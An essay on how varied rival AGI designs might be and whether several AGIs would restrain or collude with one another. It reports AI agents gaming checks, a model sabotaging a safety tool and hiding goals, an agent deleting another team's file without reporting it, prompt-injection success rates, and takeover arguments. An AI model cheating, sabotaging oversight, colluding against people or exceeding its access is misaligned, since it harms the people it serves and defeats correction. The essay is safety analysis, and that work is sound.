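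Part of the case for patchwork AGI is out of date. As evidence that individual agents are limited, Tomašev and colleagues note that most models had a time horizon below 3 hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Mozilla estimated that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, 3 hours in December 2025 would have become 12 hours by November 2026, which fits the finding that AI could by then do roughly 40% of a set of ten-hour freelance jobs acceptably.

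As agents' time horizons lengthen, fewer tasks require a group. Groups also become more capable, because each agent can do a larger share of the work, so longer time horizons do not settle which kind of AGI would come first. Tomašev and colleagues argue that research on safe interaction between agents is needed in either case, because separate AGIs would also trade and cooperate. This argument is stronger than their forecast, because someone who expects a single general model to come first can still accept it, provided that people run many copies of that model and let them work together.

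## How different AGIs would be, and whether safety work carries over

A safeguard that works on one copy of a model should work on every other copy. AGIs from different developers may have much less in common. If they are all language models, developers can apply most of what they learn about the safety of one to the others, although the models may also share flaws. If one AGI learned from text, another from video and another through something like animal drives, safety work on one of them might be of little use with the others.

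### Five designs and where their aims would come from

Developers train all the leading models of 2026 in the same basic way. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular aim. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Some scores come from people's ratings and others from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model's aims are a by-product of this training, and nobody writes them into the network.

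An experiment at Anthropic showed how far that by-product can differ from what developers want. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real ones. The model learned to cheat and also began to hide harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Training on human feedback then improved its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

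Inspectors can read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. If they have its weights, they can also look for internal patterns linked to particular ideas. The written reasoning is easier to use but less dependable, because GPT-6 Astra writes down less when told that someone is reading.

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed a design that puts an AI system's aims in a separate component. Another component, the *world model*, learns to predict how a situation will change, largely by watching video. It predicts a simplified description of what comes next and ignores details like the movement of each leaf on a tree. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, reports that LeCun equates such models with common sense, because an agent can use them to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. The aims are in a cost module, which scores how bad each predicted outcome would be, and the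 system chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

This design is attractive for safety because engineers would write part of the cost module by hand, and training could not change that part. They might include a fixed penalty for moving a robot arm quickly near a person. But the penalty applies to what the world model predicts, so the system could still cause harm it failed to foresee. A penalty for deception would also be much harder to write than one for speed. Inspectors could read the fixed costs, but the predictions are not in words. In June 2025 Meta released a world model that had learned from over a million hours of video and could plan simple movements for a robot arm, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. LeCun has since left Meta to develop the approach at a new company, but the approach remains a long way from general ability.

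The neural, logical and evolutionary parts of Ben Goertzel's hybrid, OpenCog Hyperon, all read from and add conclusions to one shared store of knowledge. Developers set the main goals explicitly, and the system works out smaller goals that serve them. An inspector could trace a conclusion back through the logical steps to its premises, which nobody can do reliably with a language model. Tracing helps less if a neural network supplied a false premise, such as "this person is a threat", because every logical step after it could be valid. No hybrid of this kind is among the leaders on the Intelligence Index. A narrower combination works well in mathematics, where a language model proposes a proof and a symbolic checker accepts or rejects every step.

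Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety, expects AGI to learn much as the human brain does. In his view, most of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life. The hypothalamus and brainstem, however, contain inborn circuits for things like hunger, pain and the pleasure of company, and signals from these circuits shape what a person learns to want. Programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the equivalent of those circuits, and the system would learn everything else from experience.

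An inspector could read the part the programmers wrote, which might be fairly short, but would learn little from it about what the system had come to want. Similarly, you can't predict from a list of human drives whether a particular person will become a nurse or a burglar. Byrnes therefore studies how inborn signals give rise to kindness and guilt, hoping that programmers could write something similar. Nobody has built such a system. Byrnes thinks the learning method it needs is still undiscovered, but that once it is found, the system might run on far less computing power than today's language models use.

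Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would have no aims of its own. One part would form theories to explain its data, and another would use the theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody had written it, and then estimate whether the sentence was true. Inspectors could examine the theories and check the probabilities against events. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, which is still at the research stage.

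Bengio would also use Scientist AI as a guard on other systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do harm, and software would block the action if the chance was above a limit. The limit has to be extremely low for an agent that takes many actions. If the limit is one in a million and an agent takes ten million actions that each fall just below it, about ten of them will still do harm. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

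Minai defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, so a system without aims would not qualify. This is partly a dispute about the term. In practice, it matters more whether companies would choose an AI that only answers questions over one that carries out tasks, and the popularity of agents in 2026 suggests that many would not.

The alternatives to language models are all well behind in general ability, so if AGI arrives within two or three years, the rival systems will probably be language models or be built around one. Researchers can already measure how similar such systems are to each other.

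### How alike language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a question when both were wrong. They used two public leaderboards, both based on multiple-choice exams.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
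| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression implies that when two models are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared base architecture (7.6).

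Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a language model to choose the best quarter of the same applicants for interview. With 20 employers choosing independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

Random guessing is a fairly weak comparison for the exam results. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. If 5% of the key is wrong, those questions account for at most an eighth of the errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of questions, but up to half the errors of one marked wrong on 10%. Two good models could then appear to share many errors because they both gave the right answer where the key was wrong.

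*Great Models Think Alike* uses a measure that corrects for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right. They would agree on about 81% by chance, so if they agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in its answers.

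Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both exams. The rise was steeper for models with extra training in following instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend, though a faulty answer key still might.

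They also tested whether a change of architecture makes models less alike. Most language models are transformers, which compare each word with the words before it. Mamba is an alternative that keeps a running summary instead. The developer of the Falcon models has released both kinds at the same size, and Goel and colleagues compared them with each other and with Meta's Llama, a transformer. They concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The numbers are more mixed than that:

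| Pair | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Instruction training made the models in every pair more alike. But the Mamba version was about 60% less similar to Llama than the transformer version was, both before and after that training, so architecture seems to matter a fair amount too. One developer's models aren't enough evidence to be sure of this. The comparison also probably understates how different a world model or a brain-like system would be, since Mamba and transformer models both learn to predict text.

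Exams have right answers, so some agreement between models is desirable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. They used another AI model to score how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When 25 models had to write a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

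In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores lacked a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated questions, which were naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as highly alike. Much of the apparent likeness therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

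Some of the evidence holds up despite the objection. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time question with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. This is close to a worst case, because they compared time with 11 other topics chosen in advance and found that its answers were among the least varied. Neither team collected answers from people, but Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' creative answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

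Together, the studies are good evidence that language models from rival companies share more mistakes and ideas than independent systems would, but weaker evidence that the models will keep becoming more alike as they improve.

### How differently language models behave

AI systems with similar knowledge may still behave differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often AI agents cheat, meaning they satisfy a check without doing the job properly or do something they shouldn't to finish it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

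The table gives some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
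| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance could easily account for the gap between the two OpenAI models, but not for a range of 62 points. Neither the broad design nor the developer determines how often an agent cheats, since all eight are language models and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, agrees with Christiano that models often learn to cheat from the rewards they get in training. The differences therefore probably come largely from what each developer rewarded and how carefully it looked for loopholes.

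This is encouraging, because a developer with a bad score could improve it without changing the design. But companies often keep their training methods secret. OpenAI's rivals can see that Astra rarely cheats, but not exactly how OpenAI achieved this.

Even an agent with the best score, which cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities if each is independent.

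Rankings also depend on the kind of misconduct. Fakti reports results from another Gray Swan test, in which attackers plant malicious instructions for a model to follow. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against a model from Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety's test of cheating produced much higher rates than Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the lowest rate, 11%, for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 39% for the next best model and 78% for Grok. Claude does well and Grok badly on both tests of cheating, so the tests seem to measure a real difference between the models, but the percentages mean little outside the test that produced them.

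Britain's AI Security Institute found smaller differences between leading models. It tested the hacking ability of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five took forbidden shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time. Rival AGIs built like these models might therefore have the same weakness to very different degrees.

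### What early alignment research was worth later

The best example of safety work that carried over is learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs things that are hard to define in code, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score, *R*, that would account for the choices. It assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

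*e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever the reward model scored highly and learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons.

The formula isn't specific to robots, so researchers could replace the clips with pairs of written answers. By 2020 they had used the method to train models to summarise text. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

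A weakness carried over along with the method. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Anyone who had studied this result had several years' warning of the same kind of mistake in Gray Swan's test, where some agents satisfy a check without doing the job.

Other early work carried over less well. In 2015, much of the small field of alignment studied idealised agents that reason logically and pursue an explicit goal. GPT-4, which appeared eight years later, had no explicit goal that anyone could examine or edit. Researchers in 2015 probably could not have aligned it without having seen a language model of that kind. Developers found methods that worked tolerably well by trying them on a series of weaker models. This is a serious argument against expecting to solve alignment for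 a design nobody has built.

Descriptions of safety problems have stayed useful longer than most proposed solutions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions mention only the cleaning. Ten years later, the agent that deleted another team's file made an almost identical error. The paper helped people recognise the problem, but it did not give developers a remedy they could apply to language models.

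The success of human feedback may lead people to overestimate how often early work proves useful for later systems. People remember it because it worked, but many other methods that researchers tested on games and simulated robots in the same years have had little influence on chatbots. Still, this one success suggests looking for methods that need only examples of behaviour and someone to judge them.

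### Whether human text makes the present design safer

Forethought suggests that the current design of AI systems might be unusually safe. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing before anyone trains it to act, so it has a detailed understanding of what people value. Developers then have to get it to act on those values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games such as StarCraft would lack this understanding, and explaining to it what people want might be much harder.

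If this is right, switching to another design could undo some of the progress made so far. It would also be a reason to prefer an earlier AGI over a later one, though Forethought thinks other considerations outweigh it.

Minai draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training process. Developers first train a very capable model on text of every kind and then try to teach it to behave well, which Minai compares to raising a person among wolves and teaching manners afterwards. The good behaviour may be superficial, and a clever prompt can sometimes bypass it. Minai would teach values at every stage of training, beginning with simple ones, as people do with children.

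Anthropic's cheating experiment gives some support to both views. The model went from cheating at programming to lying and sabotage, which suggests that human writing had taught it to associate these behaviors. When researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was allowed, the model still cheated but became far less deceptive and destructive, apparently because permitted cheating no longer implied a bad character. Strict warnings against cheating made its behavior worse. Human text thus gave the model a stereotype of a villain, but it also let researchers steer the model with a sentence of instructions.

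The advantage may shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. A model trained mostly to maximize scores is a little more like the StarCraft player, and it could still pursue other goals even if it has learned what people value. Forethought's argument is most convincing for models whose later training is fairly limited.

Minai expects future AGIs to be small, independent and extremely varied, with perhaps billions of them in robots and on computer networks. To be useful, they would need autonomy, curiosity and the ability to keep learning after release, but these qualities would also let them deceive people or abandon what their makers had taught them. Minai thinks the most anyone could achieve is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect roughly the same of well-behaved people and trained animals.

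Minai thinks all the main current methods would be inadequate for agents like these. Training on feedback depends on people being able to keep correcting the agent. Inspecting its internals becomes impractical if they keep changing, and monitoring works only for failures that somebody has thought of. Minai also expects off-switches to be futile.

These arguments are not based on experiments, and they depend on what companies decide to sell. A developer could let a household robot learn the layout of a kitchen but not revise its goals, or could collect what thousands of robots had learned and test an update before installing it. The standard Minai sets may also be too low. A person who behaves well almost all the time can do only limited damage when they behave badly, but an AGI that controlled a power grid could do far more.

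Minai asks whether developers could keep to a limited number of well-understood types of AGI, similar to species. Each new type needs its own safety research, so preparing for four types might be much easier than preparing for four hundred. The drawback is that every system of the same type could share a flaw.

### Which measures carry over

Some safeguards rely on a feature that only certain designs have.

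| Measure | What it relies on | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The system reasons in words and writes down what matters | World models and brain-like systems, which need not use words |
| Allowing cheating during training to prevent worse conduct | The system interprets an instruction using ideas from human text | Systems that have not learned from text |
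| Fixed penalties for dangerous outcomes | A separate part scores predicted outcomes | Language models, which have no such part |
| Tracing logical steps | The system stores its conclusions as explicit statements | Most neural networks |
| Detecting AGI projects by their data centres | Training takes enormous computing power | Brain-like systems, if they need as little as Byrnes expects |

The last of these doesn't require any knowledge of how an AI works, but it still wouldn't cover every kind of AI. Even a complete count of large data centres would miss a design that ran on a few hundred chips. Plan A, the slowdown proposed in *AI 2040*, depends heavily on this measure.

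Security measures carry over well. Anyone who steals the files of an AGI has the AGI, whatever its design, so limiting access to the files and checking staff carefully would protect a world model just as they protect a language model. Limits on what a system can reach also carry over. An agent without access to a laboratory's ordering system cannot order chemicals through it, however the agent learned to plan. These measures still need to be stronger for a more capable system, and a design that fits on a small computer would be easier to steal.

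Incident reports are useful across designs because they describe events. A good report records what the system could reach, what it did, who noticed and what stopped it. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a closed test environment may have a way out, which is useful to any developer, including one whose AI wasn't trained on text. Repairs are less general, because changing the rewards that led a language model to break out might not help with a system that gets its aims from a cost module.

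Testing a system's behavior requires only a task and a record of what the system did. Goel and colleagues make a similar point about their measure, which uses only a model's answers and so works across architectures and on models whose weights are secret. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, and both learned something from tests designed for different models. Anthropic rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as better aligned than its own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of false statements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

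Even so, a test may need adapting. Anthropic conceded that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks that involved external tools. Scoring can also depend on how a system is designed. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating with an AI monitor that read each model's reasoning as well as its actions. If a system doesn't reason in words, the monitor would have only the actions and would probably miss more. Results are also harder to trust if a system can recognise tests, and they go out of date if it continues to learn. To keep them current, a developer could save and test a copy of the system every week or so.

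How much to spend on each kind of safety measure depends on which AGI design one expects. If there is an 80% chance that the first AGI will be a language model, a measure that works only on language models has to be 1.25 times as effective as one that works on any design to be worth the same. If the chance is only 40%, it has to be 2.5 times as effective. Research on models' written reasoning may well meet the 1.25 threshold, because developers can use it today and it sometimes reveals a model's intentions outright.

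Work specific to language models is therefore a sensible priority for someone who expects AGI by 2028. It is much riskier if AGI arrives in the 2040s, and Hanson's advice to wait is most persuasive in that case, since nobody yet knows which design the work should fit. Security teams, reporting systems and independent testers are worth building on either timeline. They take years to establish, and the people involved can practise on language models in the meantime.

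## Whether several AGIs would restrain one another or combine against people

Human testers and security teams may struggle to keep up with an AGI that works faster and understands more than they do, though another AGI might manage it. If one developer's AGI hid a flaw in a piece of software, a rival's AGI could find it. If an AGI attacked a power grid, several others could help defend the grid. But the other AGIs would have to notice the problem and be able and willing to act. They might have the same faults as the first AGI, or gain more by joining it.

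### The case for mutual checks

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, in *Gaming the Future*, take the US Constitution as their model. Its framers faced a version of the alignment problem, since a government is far stronger than any citizen and may not share citizens' interests. They gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another, so that the system didn't depend on finding good rulers. They accepted slower government to reduce the risk of tyranny. The book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, recommends a similar arrangement of many AGIs with different goals, each dependent on the others' cooperation and too weak to overturn the rules.

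In such a system, no AI has to be trustworthy by itself. Someone who delegates a job to an AI can choose between AIs, inspect them, restrict their access, reward good work and monitor the results. Each method has gaps that another can cover. For instance, restricting access doesn't stop an AI from misusing the access its job requires, but a competitor rewarded for finding faults might catch it.

Several AGIs could also make a failure survivable, because the others could contain a faulty one while its developer worked out what had gone wrong and built a better successor. Most human societies stay fairly safe despite having plenty of criminals, because the criminals are outnumbered. This reasoning assumes that people can recognise a failure and that the first one isn't fatal.

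Some of the benefits of divided power would remain even if AGIs always obeyed their owners. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a single organisation in charge of AGI could make its values permanent, and that ruthless people would compete to run it. The organisation would also be a single target for attackers, and fewer outsiders would be testing its systems for deception.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several AGIs would be safer than one, even if most of them were misaligned. If each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned and one AGI dominates, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. With 20 such AGIs, there is an 88% chance that at least one is aligned. In a large population of AGIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might gain influence through alliances, as small countries do.

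However, one or two allies among 20 AGIs may not help people much, and people could die in a war between AGIs that had no hostility toward them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that frequent conflict could reverse their conclusion, which they hold only tentatively. People take the risk of a dominant AGI once, whereas rival AGIs could go to war in any year. If the chance of a disastrous war is 1% a year, the cumulative chance passes 5% in the sixth year and reaches 26% after thirty. Several AGIs would therefore be the safer choice only if they kept the peace for a very long time.

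### How Drexler would prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, who proposed comprehensive AI services, would divide any large project among AI systems with different jobs. In his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, competing models propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan, with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps. Separate systems check the budget, milestones and legal compliance, and report to people.

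These systems might all *collude*, meaning secretly cooperate against the people they serve. Drexler thinks designers can make this a losing strategy even for selfish and extremely capable systems, because collusion depends on conditions that designers control.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| A few systems | Many systems |
| A scheme that works if only some take part | A scheme that one defector can ruin |
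| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can see | One-off decisions that are hard to observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

A pricing example shows why repetition matters. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a week if both charge a high price. A shop that undercuts the other earns $18 that week, but afterwards both charge low prices and earn $6 a week. If there is only one week, undercutting earns more. If there is always a probability *d* of another week, keeping the price high is worth 10 / (1 − *d*) in total, and undercutting is worth 18 + 6*d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping the price high is better when *d* is more than two thirds, and the shops can do this without ever discussing it. Drexler would avoid such cooperation between AIs by using fixed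 models that remember nothing between tasks, so that each decision is like the last week of trading.

More critics can catch more harmful plans, provided they don't all make the same judgement. Suppose ten critics examine a harmful plan and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If the chances are independent, the plan gets past all ten about 11% of the time. If the critics are copies that all make the same judgement, it gets through 80% of the time. A large panel also raises more false objections. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, at least one of ten independent critics will object to about 40% of them, and somebody has to decide which objections to ignore.

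Adding more systems can even make collusion easier. If a scheme needs any three members, a larger group contains more possible trios to carry it out. Dictators often keep their inner circle small for this reason. A larger group does make a scheme harder when everyone must keep silent, so Drexler's second condition, that a single defector can ruin the scheme, is probably more important than the number of systems.

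In *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey thinks these precautions would be affordable, but that ordinary developers wouldn't take them unless many people worried about collusion. He gives Drexler's approach a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

Commercial practice in 2026 has mostly moved away from Drexler's conditions. Agents keep notes during long jobs, communicate through common protocols and are often copies of the same few models. This weakens Drexler's claim that developers would naturally build systems that resist collusion, but a company could still do so for its most dangerous decisions by using isolated critic models from several developers that keep no memory between reviews.

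### Why advanced AGIs might cooperate and leave people out

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In point 34, Yudkowsky argues that if 20 superintelligences with different goals lived alongside humanity, the obvious outcome would be that they cooperate with one another but not with people. Yudkowsky adds in point 35 that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code, and that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one.

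The argument is mainly about trust. People can't see one another's intentions, so they rely on contracts, courts and reputations. An AI that could predict what another AI's program would do might know that a promise was genuine. People could not take part in such agreements, because they cannot reliably predict what a superintelligence will do. Yudkowsky imagines one AGI checking another's engineering designs. The two want different things, but the designer could commit to sharing the gains if the checker approved a dangerous design. If the checker could verify that commitment, it would approve the design.

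The two AGIs could agree to a split without liking each other or wanting the same thing. Suppose they are equally strong and a war between them would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting and 50% from an even split, so both prefer the split, and people get nothing in either case.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to the common hope, described in *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, that people could exploit the AGIs' conflicting aims. But it assumes that people have nothing to bargain with. Suppose instead that there are two AGIs and humanity, and any two of the three could defeat the third. If the AGIs agree to split everything evenly, people can offer one of them 60% to change sides. The other AGI can then make a better offer to either party, so no agreement is stable. Once people add no strength to the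 side they join, the AGIs can safely ignore them. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore much more convincing if AGIs already control the factories, power stations and weapons than if people still do.

People might still have something to trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* discusses an AI that is better than people at every task but short of computing power. It might use each new chip for what it values most, such as finding prime numbers, and pay people to maintain its servers with something it can easily produce, like a vaccine. This is the usual economic argument for trade between unequal partners. It holds only if the AI can't take what it wants by force and people don't use too much of whatever the AI is short of. People might also earn too little to live on, just as horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived but few earned enough to cover their feed.

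McCluskey expects AIs to cooperate better with one another than with people. He compares our position to that of cats, which have been very successful at getting humans to feed and house them but had no say when humans agreed to spay them. McCluskey also doubts that AGIs of roughly human ability could combine as neatly as Yudkowsky suggests. Their aims may not be written as a clear formula that another AGI could read, and an AGI might lie about which program it was running.

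Current language models support that doubt, since nobody can predict what one will do by reading its billions of parameters. But a model may be able to predict a copy of itself quite well by considering what it would do in the same position, so AGIs built from one base model might find it easier to cooperate than AGIs of different designs.

Yudkowsky accepts that people could probably keep fairly weak AGIs from cooperating, but asks what those AGIs could achieve before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answers that they could design and test defences, which people would put in place before any dangerous AGI existed. Whatever a later AGI planned would then have limited effect. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long AGIs would be useful but still manageable. People might be able to secure most important computer networks in a few years, but could not do so in a few months.

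### How competition could wear alignment away

Well-aligned AGIs might be replaced by less aligned ones. Suppose that AIs that care about people own 90% of the resources that AIs control. Each year they spend a tenth of what they have on people and reinvest the rest. The other AIs reinvest everything, and reinvested resources double every year. After 21 years, the AIs that care about people own less than half of the total, even though none of them has changed its aims. If they spend only 1% on people, this takes about 219 years, so a small difference in spending might not matter for a long time.

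People could lose influence even if AGIs never colluded. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things, create, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, they need people less. Like some governments with large oil revenues, a government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens satisfied. Each decision to replace people with AI could be sensible for whoever makes it, and every AI involved could be doing what its owner asked.

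But competition does not always favour selfishness. Plankton compete intensely for light and nutrients, yet no single species has taken over the ocean, partly because a common species is a good target for others. Among social animals, competition has favoured affection, fairness and anger at cheats, because a group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't. AGIs might develop similar habits if they dealt with one another repeatedly, remembered who had cheated and could punish the cheats.

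This is less reassuring for people than for the AGIs, because such habits develop between parties that can help or hurt one another, and people might eventually be too weak to do either. The AGIs could be honest and generous with one another and still treat people much as people treat wild animals, with occasional kindness but little concern for their land.

The growth calculation also assumes that nobody interferes. Customers now decide which AI systems make money, and governments can tax or close the companies that run them. As long as people keep these powers, an AI that neglects people might grow more slowly, which could offset the advantage of selfish systems. If the erosion argument is right, people would need to keep control of things like courts, taxes and the electricity supply, as well as align the first AGIs.

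### Five AGIs, each with a 5% chance of misalignment

Suppose there are five AGIs and each has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, while the probability that a majority are misaligned is only about 0.1%. If misalignment instead depends entirely on one shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method they all use, the AGIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, and both probabilities are 5%.

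The middle rows of the table assume that a shared cause determines the outcome in some fraction of cases and that the chances are independent in the rest.

| Cases decided by a shared cause | At least one misaligned | A majority misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Which column matters depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If one misaligned AGI could do irreversible harm whatever the others did, perhaps by releasing a virus nobody could defend against, five independent AGIs would be over four times as dangerous as one. If a misaligned AGI could succeed only as part of a majority, five would be about 40 times safer than one.

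Reality is probably somewhere in between. Let *q* be the probability that a misaligned minority of one or two succeeds against the rest, and suppose that a misaligned majority always succeeds. The total risk from five independent AGIs is then about

0.225 × *q* + 0.001.

This is lower than the 5% risk from a single AGI only if *q* is below about 22%.

A shared cause doesn't change that threshold, but it brings the risk from five AGIs closer to the risk from one. If *q* is 5%, five independent AGIs carry a risk of 1.2%, which rises to 3.1% if a shared cause decides half of the cases. If *q* is 50%, the shared cause lowers the risk from 11.4% to 8.2%, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. Building AGIs to different designs therefore makes people safer only if defence is reasonably strong, and otherwise mainly adds ways to fail.

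Complete independence is unrealistic, since rival language models already share many mistakes. McCluskey calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect the errors in different AIs' values to be mostly uncorrelated. The 5% figure is also only an illustration. If each AGI had a 95% chance of being misaligned, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, there would be a 77% chance that all five were misaligned, leaving no aligned AGI to do the defending.

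Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a model of attack and defence that depends on timing. An AGI begins preparing an attack as soon as it is able to, and a second AGI, which arrives later, begins preparing a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the second AGI needs 30 days to prepare a defence against the first. If it is eight days behind, roughly the gap between the two leading models released in November 2026, an attack that takes less than 38 days succeeds. If it is 93 days behind, as the best open-weight model was in December, the attacker has 123 days. The defender must catch up before it can prepare, so the attacker has the advantage even if attack and defence are equally difficult.

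The model assumes that there are only two AGIs, that they never bargain, and that the defender starts with no defences in place. If people had already secured their networks and stockpiled medical supplies, the defence time could be close to zero, and an AGI eight days behind would be safe from any attack that took longer than eight days. The defender must also know who is attacking. An AGI that could make its own attack look like a rival's might start a war between two others and wait for them to weaken each other.

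### Three ways that groups of agents fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

- *Miscoordination* is a failure to work together by agents that have the same goal.
- *Conflict* occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with a result that they could have improved for at least one of them without harming any other.
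- *Collusion* is cooperation between agents that people want to compete, such as rival sellers.

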